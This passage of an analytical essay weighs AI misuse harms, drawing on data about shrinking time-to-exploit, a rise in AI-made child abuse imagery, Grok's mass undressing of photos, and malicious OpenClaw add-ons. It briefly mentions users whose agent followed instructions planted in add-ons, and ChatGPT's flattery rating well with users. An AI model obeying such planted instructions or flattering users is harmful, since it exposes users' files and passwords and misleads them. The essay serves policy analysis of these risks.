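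Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) explains the −7 as meaning that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists. The average doesn't show how many flaws this applies to. Suppose attackers use nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it. The average is then

(9 × 3 − 97) / 10 = −7

although defenders had a patch in time for nine of the ten. To know how often patches come too late, a reader would need the full list of times or at least the median.

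Rapid7's times are positive partly because officials list a flaw only after they learn of an attack, which may have happened much earlier. Its figures can't confirm or refute Google's, but the interval is shrinking in both series. Both leave out the great majority of flaws, which have no known attack. By Rapid7's count, attackers used only 0.8% of the flaws published in 2025. A maintainer with 100 new reports may therefore have one that needs fixing urgently and little idea which.

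AI doesn't explain most of the change. Google's average fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop came by 2024, before AI tools that could find serious holes became cheap. Google's report describes criminals who optimise for speed and spies who look for holes in routers and other equipment that companies seldom monitor. AI may well be speeding up attacks now, but we can't tell from this series by how much.

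When attackers exploit a flaw before defenders find it, more public scrutiny helps only if it finds flaws earlier. This is the main reason to give vetted defenders a powerful model before everyone else. Quick repairs still matter after the first attacks. In 2025 at least two groups broke into Microsoft's SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents, before a patch was available. Three more groups later used the same weaknesses against organisations that could have protected themselves.

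### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to examine child sexual abuse material, has some of the best figures on how people misuse image generators. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the charity identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

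Together these numbers imply that the count of still images fell by about a third in 2025, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. But The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 for the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025.

Offenders are unlikely to have cut back sharply for a year and then started again. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the totals depend partly on where the charity's analysts look and what the public reports. The true amount is certainly larger than what the charity found. But a change in where analysts looked could hardly explain a 260-fold rise in videos. The IWF notes that many more open-source video models became available that year.

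AI material is still a small part of the problem. The IWF dealt with 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse images of all kinds in 2025, up 7% from 291,730, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). One report can cover many images, so calculating AI's share by dividing the number of AI images or videos by the number of reports would be misleading. The AI videos were more extreme on average, with 65% in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other illegal videos.

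The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make child sexual abuse material. Offenders can run these models offline, without filters or monitoring. They can also fine-tune them on an ordinary computer with a small set of pictures, which produces a small file that is easy to share. In December 2025, analysts found 202 of these customised models in a single forum, including some that imitated identified victims.

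Offenders in these forums advised one another against hosted services such as Grok, and some forums banned anyone who used them. They feared that a company would keep records and that the police could trace them. This is fairly direct evidence that monitoring deters some offenders, whatever the quality of a service's filters, and open models can't offer that protection. However, the IWF doesn't estimate what share of the images comes from open models, and the group it observed was cautious. The people who used Grok to make sexualised pictures of children on a public website were evidently less careful.

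Specialists could find some of these dangers before release if the law allowed the necessary tests. The IWF says the British government has acted to allow designated bodies, including the IWF, to test whether AI models can produce abuse material.

### What would have happened anyway

People edited photos to humiliate others long before Grok, and thieves hid malware in software add-ons long before OpenClaw. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that critics of openness should count only the marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do. If people make 1,000 abusive pictures with a new tool and would have made 700 of them with older tools, the new tool has added 300.

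Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step test for open models. An analyst should describe the threat, the existing harm and the defences against it, then show what risk the model adds, assess how easily people could defend themselves against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. When they applied the test to seven studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, but the test doesn't always favour openness. In their own assessments, the added risk from open models was low for finding software vulnerabilities and considerable for fake intimate images.

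The finding on vulnerabilities is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had used open models to find vulnerabilities automatically, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. AI has since found serious flaws in curl and Firefox. Repeating the test today would require data on what attackers do with comparable open models, which the time-to-exploit figures don't provide.

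Even if all 311,762 of Grok's images from the nine days before the surge had been sexualised pictures of women, the number of such pictures would still have risen by about 1.5 million in the next nine days. Some of Grok's users, though nobody knows how many, would otherwise have gone to "nudify" websites, which undress people in photos and had tens of millions of visitors before Grok. But those sites don't post the results publicly on a large social network, and the people who joined in after Musk's joke were probably not all regular users of them. The added harm was therefore almost certainly large, though no one can measure it.

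Grok was also a hosted service, so this case supports Kapoor and colleagues' warning against assuming that closed models are safer. The damage came from letting the public edit photos of real people without an effective block.

Researchers mostly don't know how much additional theft resulted from OpenClaw's release. ClawSpiral compares the malicious add-ons to earlier attacks on the public libraries from which programmers download JavaScript and Python code. The same thieves might have used those libraries instead. But OpenClaw gave them new victims who had connected their files and passwords to an agent that followed instructions. To estimate the additional theft, researchers would need to know how many people installed the add-ons and how many of the thefts would have happened by another route.

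**Abuse imagery.** Open image generators as a group have plainly added to the harm, because photo-editing software could already be used to make fake abuse images, but only slowly and by skilled users. This is clearest for realistic video, which the IWF had almost never seen before 2025. A new image generator released today may add much less harm, because offenders already have older ones on their computers and nobody can recall them.

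If each of ten releases adds 5% to the existing harm, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet together they raise the harm by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to the excuse that someone else will publish anyway also applies here. A government setting rules for all models should look at their combined risk, even though a developer deciding about one model may reasonably look at its marginal risk.

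Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't compare a release's benefits with its risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. It can also require evidence that exists only after people have been hurt.

### Who is harmed and who can stop it

| Case | Who misused the system | Whom they harmed | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Ordinary users of X | The people in the pictures, whether or not they used Grok | xAI, which also owned the website |
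| OpenClaw | Thieves | Mostly its users, and sometimes their employers | The maintainers, and owners who updated their copies |
| Open image generators | Offenders, often offline | Children, including victims of earlier abuse | Developers before release, and afterwards mainly police and websites |

People report a flaw when it causes them trouble. OpenClaw's users were at risk from its flaws, so they had good reason to want them fixed. But for someone who asked Grok to undress a classmate and got the picture, the feature had worked. If xAI had judged it by user satisfaction, it might have looked like a success, much as ChatGPT's flattery did in OpenAI's user ratings.

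A person shown in a faked sexual image may not find out until strangers have seen it. She can ask the website to remove it, but she can't change the tool that made it and often doesn't know who else has a copy. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) describes a British service through which children can report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, 420 of these reports concerned images the children believed were faked or altered, more than the 397 in all of 2025. The service can help stop an image from spreading, but it can't fix the image generator.

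Correction always comes too late for victims like these. A company can fix a chatbot's bad arithmetic and give the same user the right answer the next day, but it can't make people forget a picture they have seen. In a 2017 Canadian survey cited by the IWF, nearly 70% of survivors of recorded child abuse said they constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them. Updating OpenClaw doesn't undo the theft of a password either, though the owner can change the password.

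With harms of this kind, the most important factor is how much damage people can do before anyone intervenes. The operator of a hosted service can limit that in advance, for instance by pausing a feature whenever its use jumps. Grok had been posting about 35,000 images a day. A pause triggered at three times that number would have taken effect after about five hours at the surge's average rate. The jump began on New Year's Eve and might have been harmless, so somebody would have had to check the images. A random sample of 100 would have included about 40 sexualised pictures of women.
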